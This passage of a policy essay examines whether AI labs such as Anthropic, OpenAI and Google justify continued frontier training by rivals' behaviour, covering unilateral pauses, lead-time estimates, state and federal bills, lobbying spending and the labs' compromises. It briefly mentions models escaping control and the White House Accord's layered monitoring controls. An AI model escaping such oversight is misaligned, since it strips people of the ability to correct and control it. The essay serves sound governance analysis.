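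Those were appeals, though, and the people who made them gave up very little. The Mythos decision did involve a sacrifice, and it got a response, but security experts could test that danger for themselves. A halt that required a large sacrifice would prove that a lab believed in the danger, but legislators would still want to know whether the lab was right. A halt with good evidence would probably lead to hearings, some new bills and awkward questions for rivals. A binding slowdown within a few months seems much less likely. The labs are wrong to treat the alarm as worthless, but advocates of a lone pause shouldn't count on it to stop everyone else.

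### Offering a draw while ahead

Karnofsky's second reply is that rivals are more likely to accept a slowdown backed by regulation if they don't expect to win without one, so the leader in the race is the most credible party to propose one. A lab that halted and fell to third place would be like a losing chess player asking for a draw, with no lead to give up in return.

Events in September give this some support. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its rivals endorsed Amodei's proposal. They might have been less interested in the same proposal from a company that had fallen behind. But the break-in had also frightened the whole industry, so Anthropic's position may not have mattered much.

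The argument is a stronger reason for a lab to make its offer while it is ahead than for it not to halt. A lab that stops training doesn't lose its lead immediately, so it could halt, make its offer at once, and start training again if nobody had accepted by the time a rival drew close. The lab would then be giving up training time to make the offer, and rivals would have a reason to answer quickly.

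Karnofsky's reasoning also has no obvious stopping point. If a bigger lead always makes the offer more credible, a lab can always argue for training one more model first. The lab most confident of winning also has the least reason to agree to a mutual pause. And Amodei concedes that a lab keeps some influence after losing first place.

### The lead as a budget

A lab's lead is the time its rivals would need to match its best model. The lab can spend some of that time going slower without anybody overtaking it. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If it stops making any progress, and the others continue at the same speed, its position changes like this:

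| Length of the halt | Against the American rival | Against the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 3 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| 6 weeks | 1.5 months ahead | 7.5 months ahead |
| 3 months | Level | 6 months ahead |
| 5 months | 2 months behind | 4 months ahead |
| 12 months | 9 months behind | 3 months behind |

The starting figures are illustrative but close to Amodei's. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore calls a six-week delay "very substantial". That would be true if everything had stopped, but if Lifland's estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic used only a small part of the time it could spare.

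Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarises his claim that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei described the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself as "absolutely correct". The newer claim is more permissive because it allows America to slow down until its lead is gone.

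Bauschard objects that nobody has said what the lead is in. A country can be ahead on benchmarks and behind in robotics or manufacturing, and its lead matters only where it changes what one side can do to the other. He goes too far in suggesting that Amodei assumes Chinese AI will stay obedient, since Amodei also says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks. But it is also worth asking what a company's lead is in. One lab may be ahead in coding and behind in science, and its rivals may have stronger models that they haven't released. A lab deciding how long it can stop without falling behind would have to guess at most of this.

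Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks months are the wrong unit for measuring America's lead. He estimates that America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Those two numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. An American lab that halved its research computing power would still move about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese one, so it could slow down a lot and still extend its lead.

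Other estimates of the hardware gap are similar or larger. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a figure of ten to one, and estimates that the safety rules people are asking for would cost 1% or 2%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an Anthropic policy paper cites an analysis that puts the total computing capacity of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close anyway, partly through smuggled chips and foreign data centres. If so, better enforcement of export controls could enlarge the budget.

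Extra computing power helps a lab that slows down more than one that stops, because a lab that isn't training doesn't use it until it resumes. It also gives a lab little advantage over another American company with similar resources. On Amodei's figures, though, Anthropic might lose first place by halting for four or five months without putting China ahead.

The labs' argument against stopping alone is much stronger for long halts. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and that America's lead is far shorter than that. Even the "extra year or two" of alignment work that Amodei hoped for in September is longer than his own estimate of the lead. One lab could therefore take a few months of extra care, and perhaps attempt negotiation, without losing the lead, but it couldn't stop for as long as either man thinks the problem needs.

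### If others would do it anyway

Even if the labs are right that a lone halt would change nothing, some people would still think a lab ought to stop. The June essay calls a lone pause the only morally correct move, whatever its chances. By analogy, a hired killer can't excuse a murder by saying that someone else would have taken the job.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job researching them. If he turns it down, it will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who cares only about outcomes would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does and treated his deepest commitments as just another item in a calculation.

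Anthropic's reason for existing resembles the case for George taking the job, but the comparison is awkward because George would do some good by working slowly, while Anthropic works at the front of its field and, by its chief executive's own account, speeds it up. Other labs can also compare themselves to George. Each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, as Lawfare points out, but at most one of them can be more careful than all the rest.

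The June essay also questions whether having a careful lab at the front is worth much. If alignment is easy, whoever leads will manage it, since even a reckless company doesn't want to lose control of its own AI. If it is extremely hard, it doesn't matter whose model causes the disaster. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where it does matter who leads because only a careful developer would solve the problem.

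The comparison with murder also has limits. Training a model usually harms nobody directly. It imposes a risk and offers benefits, as driving and chemical plants do, and people accept many risks of that kind. Frontier AI is harder to excuse because the labs themselves say the harm could be catastrophic, and because most of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. So the moral argument depends on how dangerous a particular model is. In February, Karnofsky didn't think the catastrophic risk from existing systems was high. If he was right, training them wasn't the kind of act that is wrong whatever others do.

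If a lab had strong evidence that its next model would probably escape its control, a rival's willingness to build the same thing would be about as good an excuse as a hired killer's claim that someone else would have taken the job. In most real decisions, a lab will be unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. It is then reasonable to ask what rivals would do, as long as the lab doesn't use the answer as a reason to stop looking for evidence.

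## Whether labs lobby for the coordination they say they need

A lab that keeps training because its rivals would continue without it should want to stop them too, and the surest way is a law that binds every lab. The labs' lobbying is therefore a test of the coordination defence. A lab that believes in the defence should spend money and political capital on binding rules, including rules that restrict the lab itself, while one that uses it as cover should prefer rules that are weak, late or mostly a burden on others.

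The test has limits. Even a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would rather see everyone forced to pause than everyone racing, so its support for a law doesn't show what it would do without one. Large companies may also like rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The most informative cases are ones where a rule would have made the lab do something new, or where the lab gave something up to support it.

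The labs began by asking for substantial regulation. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Two months later Amodei told the same subcommittee that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release.

### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which came close to a compulsory pause pledge. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, even during training, and write a safety protocol that included the conditions for a shutdown. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Each lab would have written its own shutdown conditions, but its large rivals would have had to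 write some too.

In its first letter on California's SB 1047, in July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill only if legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators did much of this, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it covered any company doing business in the state, wherever its engineers lived, and that it mostly asked labs to do what they had already promised. Newsom vetoed it in September.

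Amodei explained in a footnote to his June 2026 essay why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. Anthropic had found with its own RSP that unimportant requirements can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while a fixed list misses some of the biggest risks. A law is also much harder to correct than a company's own policy. This is a fair objection to a detailed rulebook, but the final SB 1047 left the content of the protocols largely to the developers. The explanation also fits poorly with his 2023 testimony, when he thought Congress could already require tests. And he now wants government to be able to act before harm occurs, a power Anthropic asked California to narrow.

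He may have changed his mind as the evidence of danger got stronger. But when a bill that could have bound every large lab needed only a signature to become law, the most sympathetic of the three companies was lukewarm about it.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, required much less. Labs must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the law otherwise mainly covers reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. It doesn't make a lab stop unless the lab's own framework does. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic already published a framework, so the endorsement committed it to little that was new. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements.

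OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, a small advocacy group that had co-sponsored the bill, as part of its legal fight with Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had demanded the group's private messages about SB 53, which he called intimidation. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a company eager for binding rules would probably have treated their advocates more gently.

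### New York, Illinois and Brussels

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a stopping condition, a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the bill was too broad and might impose large fines for minor technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and made the law much more like SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the amended law.

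Amodei counts RAISE, SB 53 and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. This slightly overstates Anthropic's help with RAISE, since one of its founders criticised the version with a stopping condition before the company supported the version without one.

Within three weeks of the publication of the EU's Code of Practice, all three companies had agreed to sign it, thereby accepting its stopping condition. Google's Kent Walker warned at the time that the Code and the AI Act risked slowing AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, which shows that companies could decline, but the AI Act would have applied to the three companies whether or not they signed.

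### Overriding state laws

In March 2025 filings to the White House, OpenAI and Google each asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier AI. Altman had recommended licensing in 2023, but two months after the filings he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them.

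Amodei attacked the moratorium on state AI laws in the *New York Times*, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) describes this as a failure that the industry then prepared to reverse with election spending. Amodei's opposition is probably the best evidence in Anthropic's favor from before 2026, because the White House and much of the industry wanted the moratorium, and Anthropic gained no obvious advantage over its rivals from states setting their own rules.

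Amodei had allowed in that article, though, that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws. By November 2026 he wanted more, writing in passages that Mowshowitz quotes that a federal bill should mostly set minimum requirements that states are usually free to exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, strongly agrees with both points.

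### Where the money went

A super PAC is a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest one focused on AI is Leading the Future, which wants rapid AI development and lighter regulation. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), it had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its donors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are also major backers.

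That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules and has three affiliated super PACs. Amodei later gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts total gifts from companies and individuals on both sides at more than $180 million before the midterm elections.

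The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help him in February, when a super PAC backed by AI billionaires had already spent $1.1 million attacking him. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. About $21.3 million of that, or 42%, was for or against Bores, who lost in June. Bores thinks the spending drew attention to AI as an issue. Other legislators could also see from it that sponsoring a bill like RAISE could lead to heavy spending against them.

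Leading the Future was more careful in the general election. Bot Mutiny reports that it had spent $7.4 million on those races by 26 October while holding $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change to a backlash from both parties. The industry's advertisements also avoided siding with one party. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

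Brockman, OpenAI's president, was paying to elect opponents of regulation while the company said that governments should set the rules. His donations are not OpenAI's, and it would be unfair to treat every Leading the Future advertisement as company policy, but an outsider trying to work out what OpenAI wants can't ignore his spending.

Anthropic funded the other side, but modestly. Its $20 million gift to Public First Action was about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, and less than 0.03% of what Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals. At the end of that month, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the group nothing more. Anthropic may have spent money in other ways.

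The Spokesman-Review reports that Public First's early advertisements praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's safety online and Senator Pete Ricketts's support for keeping AI chips from China. These ads weren't about slowing AI either. Such campaigns may elect people who will later vote for stronger rules, but they do little to build a mandate for a pause.

### Three proposals in the summer of 2026

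In his June essay, Amodei went beyond transparency and called for something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He wrote of anything stricter, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

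The law Amodei proposed in June would still have let a lab train a blocked model and use it internally, so it would not have covered the situation that worried him most by September.

On 17 June, Amodei and Hassabis took a proposal to the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains. They asked for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relies on people who described a private lunch to CNBC. Amodei wanted the coalition's members to share access to frontier models, trade chips among themselves but not with China, and cooperate against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Altman wanted a forum to agree on testing standards and give impartial analysis of risks. Canada's prime minister agreed that the United States could lead, but nobody made a binding commitment.

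Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that the world should have the option of a verified pause. There is no sign in these accounts, which are secondhand and incomplete, that anyone raised the idea at lunch. A coalition that shuts China out of the chip trade would be an odd starting point for a pause that China has to join. The exclusion might work as pressure, and Amodei hopes in his essay that the whole world will eventually want to join the coalition, but that could take years.

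In July Hassabis published his own plan, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares with Amodei's and Altman's. Amodei's agency would have legal power to block models from the first day. Hassabis preferred a body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it under federal oversight, and its reviews would start as voluntary but could become a condition of selling a model. Altman proposed a forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

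By this test, Amodei's plan was the strongest, because it didn't depend on labs volunteering. Altman's was the most ambitious internationally, and a big change from fourteen months earlier, when he had called approval before release disastrous. Hassabis's would have required the least of Google at the start. But all three concentrated on who may use or sell a finished model, and none went as far as the employees' statement that same month, which called for tools to slow development itself. Axios also reports the common worry about regulatory capture, since the big labs already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a certification process and start-ups don't.

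### One day in Washington

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
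2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". A company has to fix problems, but it doesn't have to stop training while fixing them. Basu reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

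The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill with real obligations. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. The 45-day requirement would have delayed releases a little, but the bill as described put no limit on training.

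Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting to Warner's request for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. Earlier that month, the Senate had blocked Republican John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill in the same way, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

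The accord probably made a law slightly less likely in the short run. When reporters asked House Speaker Mike Johnson about legislation, he praised the industry's statement of principles and promised only further deliberation. The signatories could hardly have refused the president in public, and Amodei said more was needed. But a lab using coordination as cover would hope for a voluntary agreement that politicians can point to instead of legislating.

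A third bill makes the comparison between the companies less flattering to Anthropic. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft presumably came from the talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of those talks, while Anthropic was sceptical, along with Democrats and AI safety groups, who thought the result might let the industry police itself.

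So OpenAI was friendlier than Anthropic to a negotiation that might have given the government power to block a model. Anthropic was wrong to be so cool about it if that power would have been real, but right if it would have been weak, because the country would then have given up state laws for very little. The talks had stalled by the end of the month with no agreed bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), so nobody can say how strong the power would have been.

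### The five principles of November

On 30 November Amodei published what he called an early outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models. The government can block releases and also internal training and use, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary decisions.
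3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, for instance by making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would let the government order a lab to pause. The fourth would require a short pause in one kind of work after each big advance, and the fifth would slow everyone down but not necessarily stop anyone. None of the labs' earlier proposals covered here would have let the American government halt a training run. If Congress enacted these principles, Anthropic could no longer say that a halt would hand the lead to an American rival, because the same law would bind that rival.

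Stanton also quotes Amodei as saying he wants compulsion because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public, even if all the others are careful. Here Amodei is using the coordination defence to argue for law, and the defence is much easier to respect when used this way.

Some of the package is convenient for Anthropic. Amodei pairs the speed limits with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a competitor's outputs), both of which would protect the company from its Chinese competitors. But a government veto over training runs is a serious constraint for any company to invite, and the voluntary steps he announced with the principles are much weaker.

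The proposal took less courage than it would have a year earlier, because Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and a spokesperson for their Senate leader had said that AI would be a top priority. It is still unlikely to become law soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, though Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. If Cohen is right, Anthropic can support strong rules for two years without having to follow them.

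### What it cost them

| Measure | Could it make a lab stop? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Lukewarm support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed |
| Overriding state laws (2025) | No | Fought the moratorium | Had asked for a federal override | Had asked for a federal override |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes, if it can't make the risks acceptable | Signed | Signed | Signed, with misgivings |
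| Own plan, summer 2026 | It could keep a model off the market | Compulsory from the start | International certification | Voluntary at first |
| White House Accord (2026) | No | Signed, called it "a start" | Signed | Signed |

Anthropic has the best record of the three, but many of the measures it endorsed required little change from it. SB 53 and the signed version of RAISE mostly required what it was already doing. It was least enthusiastic about SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE, the two proposals that would have restricted it most.

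Opposing the White House was riskier. Trump was still against regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". On 12 June the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, citing a reported jailbreak, and the company disabled both worldwide until the government relented. Nobody has shown that this was a punishment for lobbying. Still, a company has a strong reason to keep quiet when the administration can take its products off the market, and Anthropic didn't keep quiet. That is hard to explain if its calls for regulation were only a pose, although a reputation for responsibility may well attract customers and recruits.

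OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. It opposed SB 1047, supported the weakened RAISE Act, and was the friendliest lab to the Senate talks, while its president financed the other side. This looks more like a preference for one federal rule, negotiated with people it gets on with, than a settled plan to avoid regulation. Google has been the quietest of the three. Hassabis favours a general pause, but the rules he has proposed would do the least to bring one about.

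A law could also require every frontier lab to state in writing which findings would make it halt, and to halt if it finds them. SB 1047 included a version of this requirement in 2024. Such a law would turn the unconditional pledge into a mutual one, so a lab could no longer object that its rivals had promised nothing. It would not resolve Karnofsky's doubt that anyone can specify the right findings in advance. Amodei's five principles don't include this requirement, but Anthropic could ask Congress for it in January.

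## Compromises that labs have justified by competition

A lab with no fixed stopping point usually still has smaller limits, such as whose money it will accept or how well it must guard a model. Critics argue that such a lab gives up these limits one at a time, justifying each change by what its rivals are doing.

### How one concession leads to the next

Suppose a lab thinks its place at the frontier is worth 5 units of extra risk. Over several years it faces eight choices in which conceding adds 1 unit of risk and refusing would, it expects, lose it that place. It can't undo the risks it has already accepted, so each time it compares only the next unit with 5 and concedes. It ends up accepting 8 units of risk to keep something worth 5. The numbers are illustrative, but a lab can strike a bad bargain this way without ever making an obviously bad decision.

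A lab that had foreseen all eight choices would have refused the first. A fixed stopping point is useful because it makes the lab think in advance about the combined effect of its choices.

Concessions can also make it harder for a lab to refuse later ones. A lab that raises money to keep up must then satisfy investors and pay for computing power, so it would lose more by slowing down. Its rivals may cite its behavior to justify their own, and each lab can sincerely believe it is only responding to the others.

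A series of abandoned limits doesn't prove the critics right, because an honest lab that kept discovering its early rules were naive would also abandon them.

### The assurances about the frontier

Mikhail Samin made one of the most detailed versions of this charge in a 2025 critique of Anthropic. He claims that Amodei often said in private that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it later did.

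The evidence for the private assurances is mostly recollection. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, but the message in which he said so is no longer online. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls talking to Amodei in October 2022 and getting the same impression, that Anthropic would train models at or near the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones to the public. Samin adds, without naming a source, that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which was also an early investor, understood Amodei the same way.

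These accounts are too similar to dismiss as careless listening, but Samin produces no written promise. The closest published text is Anthropic's 2023 statement that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which rules out very little.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Some employees later said that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been a de facto priority a couple of years earlier. Anthropic argued publicly that safety research needs frontier models. That explains why it trained them, but not why it released one it thought was ahead of its rivals'. Presumably it wanted the revenue and influence.

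In the month of that release, Hubinger described how Anthropic had moved from trying to think carefully about when to release models to writing commitments into its RSP and scaling within them. Anthropic had replaced an informal limit on its speed with a formal one, and in February 2026 it dropped the formal limit's promise to pause. This case fits the critics' mechanism most closely, because by the time Anthropic reconsidered the formal limit, hardly anyone was asking whether it should be at the frontier.

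### What else Samin can document

Samin's evidence is stronger when he compares published texts. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" in training. Samin found that Anthropic dropped this promise from later versions without announcing the change or listing it among the changes. He also found that by October 2024 Anthropic had removed its promise to define the tests for the next level in advance, but acknowledged this only in the following version.

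He finds a similar shift in how Anthropic talks about danger. In 2023 it wrote that it should act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the claim that developers would have no way to control the technology. His remark comes close to moving the burden of proof from those who say the technology is safe to those who say it is dangerous.

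Some of his other claims rest on named witnesses. Anthropic asked some departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing it and from revealing the ban. Neel Nanda, who signed one, confirmed that it explicitly required secrecy about the ban. A co-founder had said only that some agreements were unclear on that point. This is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's candor at the time, but nobody cited competition to justify the agreements.

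Samin's account of what Anthropic's lobbyists said in private relies mostly on unnamed sources. He has reason to protect them, and says he sometimes saw supporting documents, but readers can't check this part of his case.

In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security rule on theft by insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has worked with the company, thought this might be a significant reduction in security. Anthropic's stated reason didn't mention competitors, so critics infer competitive pressure from the timing alone. They may be right, since a strict reading of the old rule could have delayed the release, but the timing is much weaker evidence than if the company itself had cited competition.

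### Gulf money

Amodei made such an argument in July 2025, when he told staff on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The company had previously turned down Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. Amodei had also written that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, calls the decision an ethical reversal.

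The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the leaked message, in which Amodei acknowledged that the investment would "enrich dictators" and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder" without access to that money.

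He deserves some credit for not pretending that the compromise was harmless, although he was writing to employees and didn't choose to publish the message. He also warned that investors who might put in more money later could gain what he called soft power over the company. As a new limit, he proposed that Anthropic see how much it could raise without accepting conditions, and refuse any that investors asked for.

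Samin doubts that it would. He says Anthropic lobbied very hard against a provision of California's SB 1047 that would have made cloud companies check who their customers were. The provision barely affected Anthropic, he says, but it did affect Amazon, its investor and supplier. If that is true, an investor had already influenced the company's politics without any formal condition, but outsiders can't easily verify his claim.

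The memo's argument also looks weaker in hindsight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand. It had therefore spent only about $10 billion of the money it raised, whatever share came from the Gulf. Amodei couldn't have known in July 2025 how easily Anthropic would raise money, but the unspent billions are a reason to be skeptical when a lab says that competition leaves it no choice about whose money to take.

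### Going public

Anthropic raised far more money when it went public in November 2026. Its share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* had predicted that a listing would force the company either to put shareholders first or to adopt a structure that kept its founders in charge.

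According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its share sale, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the board. Anthropic chose to give its founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters through a single special share. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote to make the company train faster. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so the freedom to slow down depends heavily on what the founders want.

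Investors also knew that the company's legal purpose wasn't only profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some might pay less for the shares because of this. The final price was above the expected range, so any discount was evidently small.

Anthropic's business plan is a bigger obstacle to slowing down. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power. The cash it had in October and the $81 billion it raised in November would cover about a quarter of that. It doesn't owe the money all at once, and it could use the computing power to serve customers during a halt in training. But it would find it much harder to pay its bills during a long halt now than in 2023, when it was a small company and promised to keep its finances ready for one.

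According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that its core plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. It presented pacing as a job for the whole industry. Anthropic was therefore using competition to justify the same activity that Amodei wants a legal speed limit on. Anthropic did disclose the danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business, including possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz nonetheless thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

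*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from the summer before the sale, asks who in a public company keeps the authority to stop the next model, and whether anyone would notice if they used it. The founders still have that authority. Outsiders should also notice a long halt more easily, because a listed company must tell investors about important changes to its business. Anthropic is thus still free to slow down, but the listing has made doing so more costly.

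### OpenAI's testing and mission

OpenAI faces similar accusations. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine new models, down from months. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations could be true, and shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, but some testers, who were in a good position to judge, thought the process had become less thorough.

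The change in OpenAI's mission is weaker evidence. OpenAI used to describe its mission in tax filings as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the filing for 2024 omits the word "safely". But the newer wording closely follows OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so the company didn't invent it under recent pressure. OpenAI also didn't give competition as the reason for the change.

### A refusal that cost money

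Anthropic also held to a limit in the same week of February 2026 that it dropped its promise to pause. It refused a demand from the Defense Department even though a rival was ready to take its place.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the dates from a court opinion. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Amodei until 27 February to agree.

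Amodei refused on the 26th. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might prove critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. Anthropic could therefore lift its limit on such weapons one day without contradicting his statement.

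The government had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never applied to an American company. It carried out the threat in March, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump told every federal agency to stop using them.

Anthropic sued. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked the wider ban, but in September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

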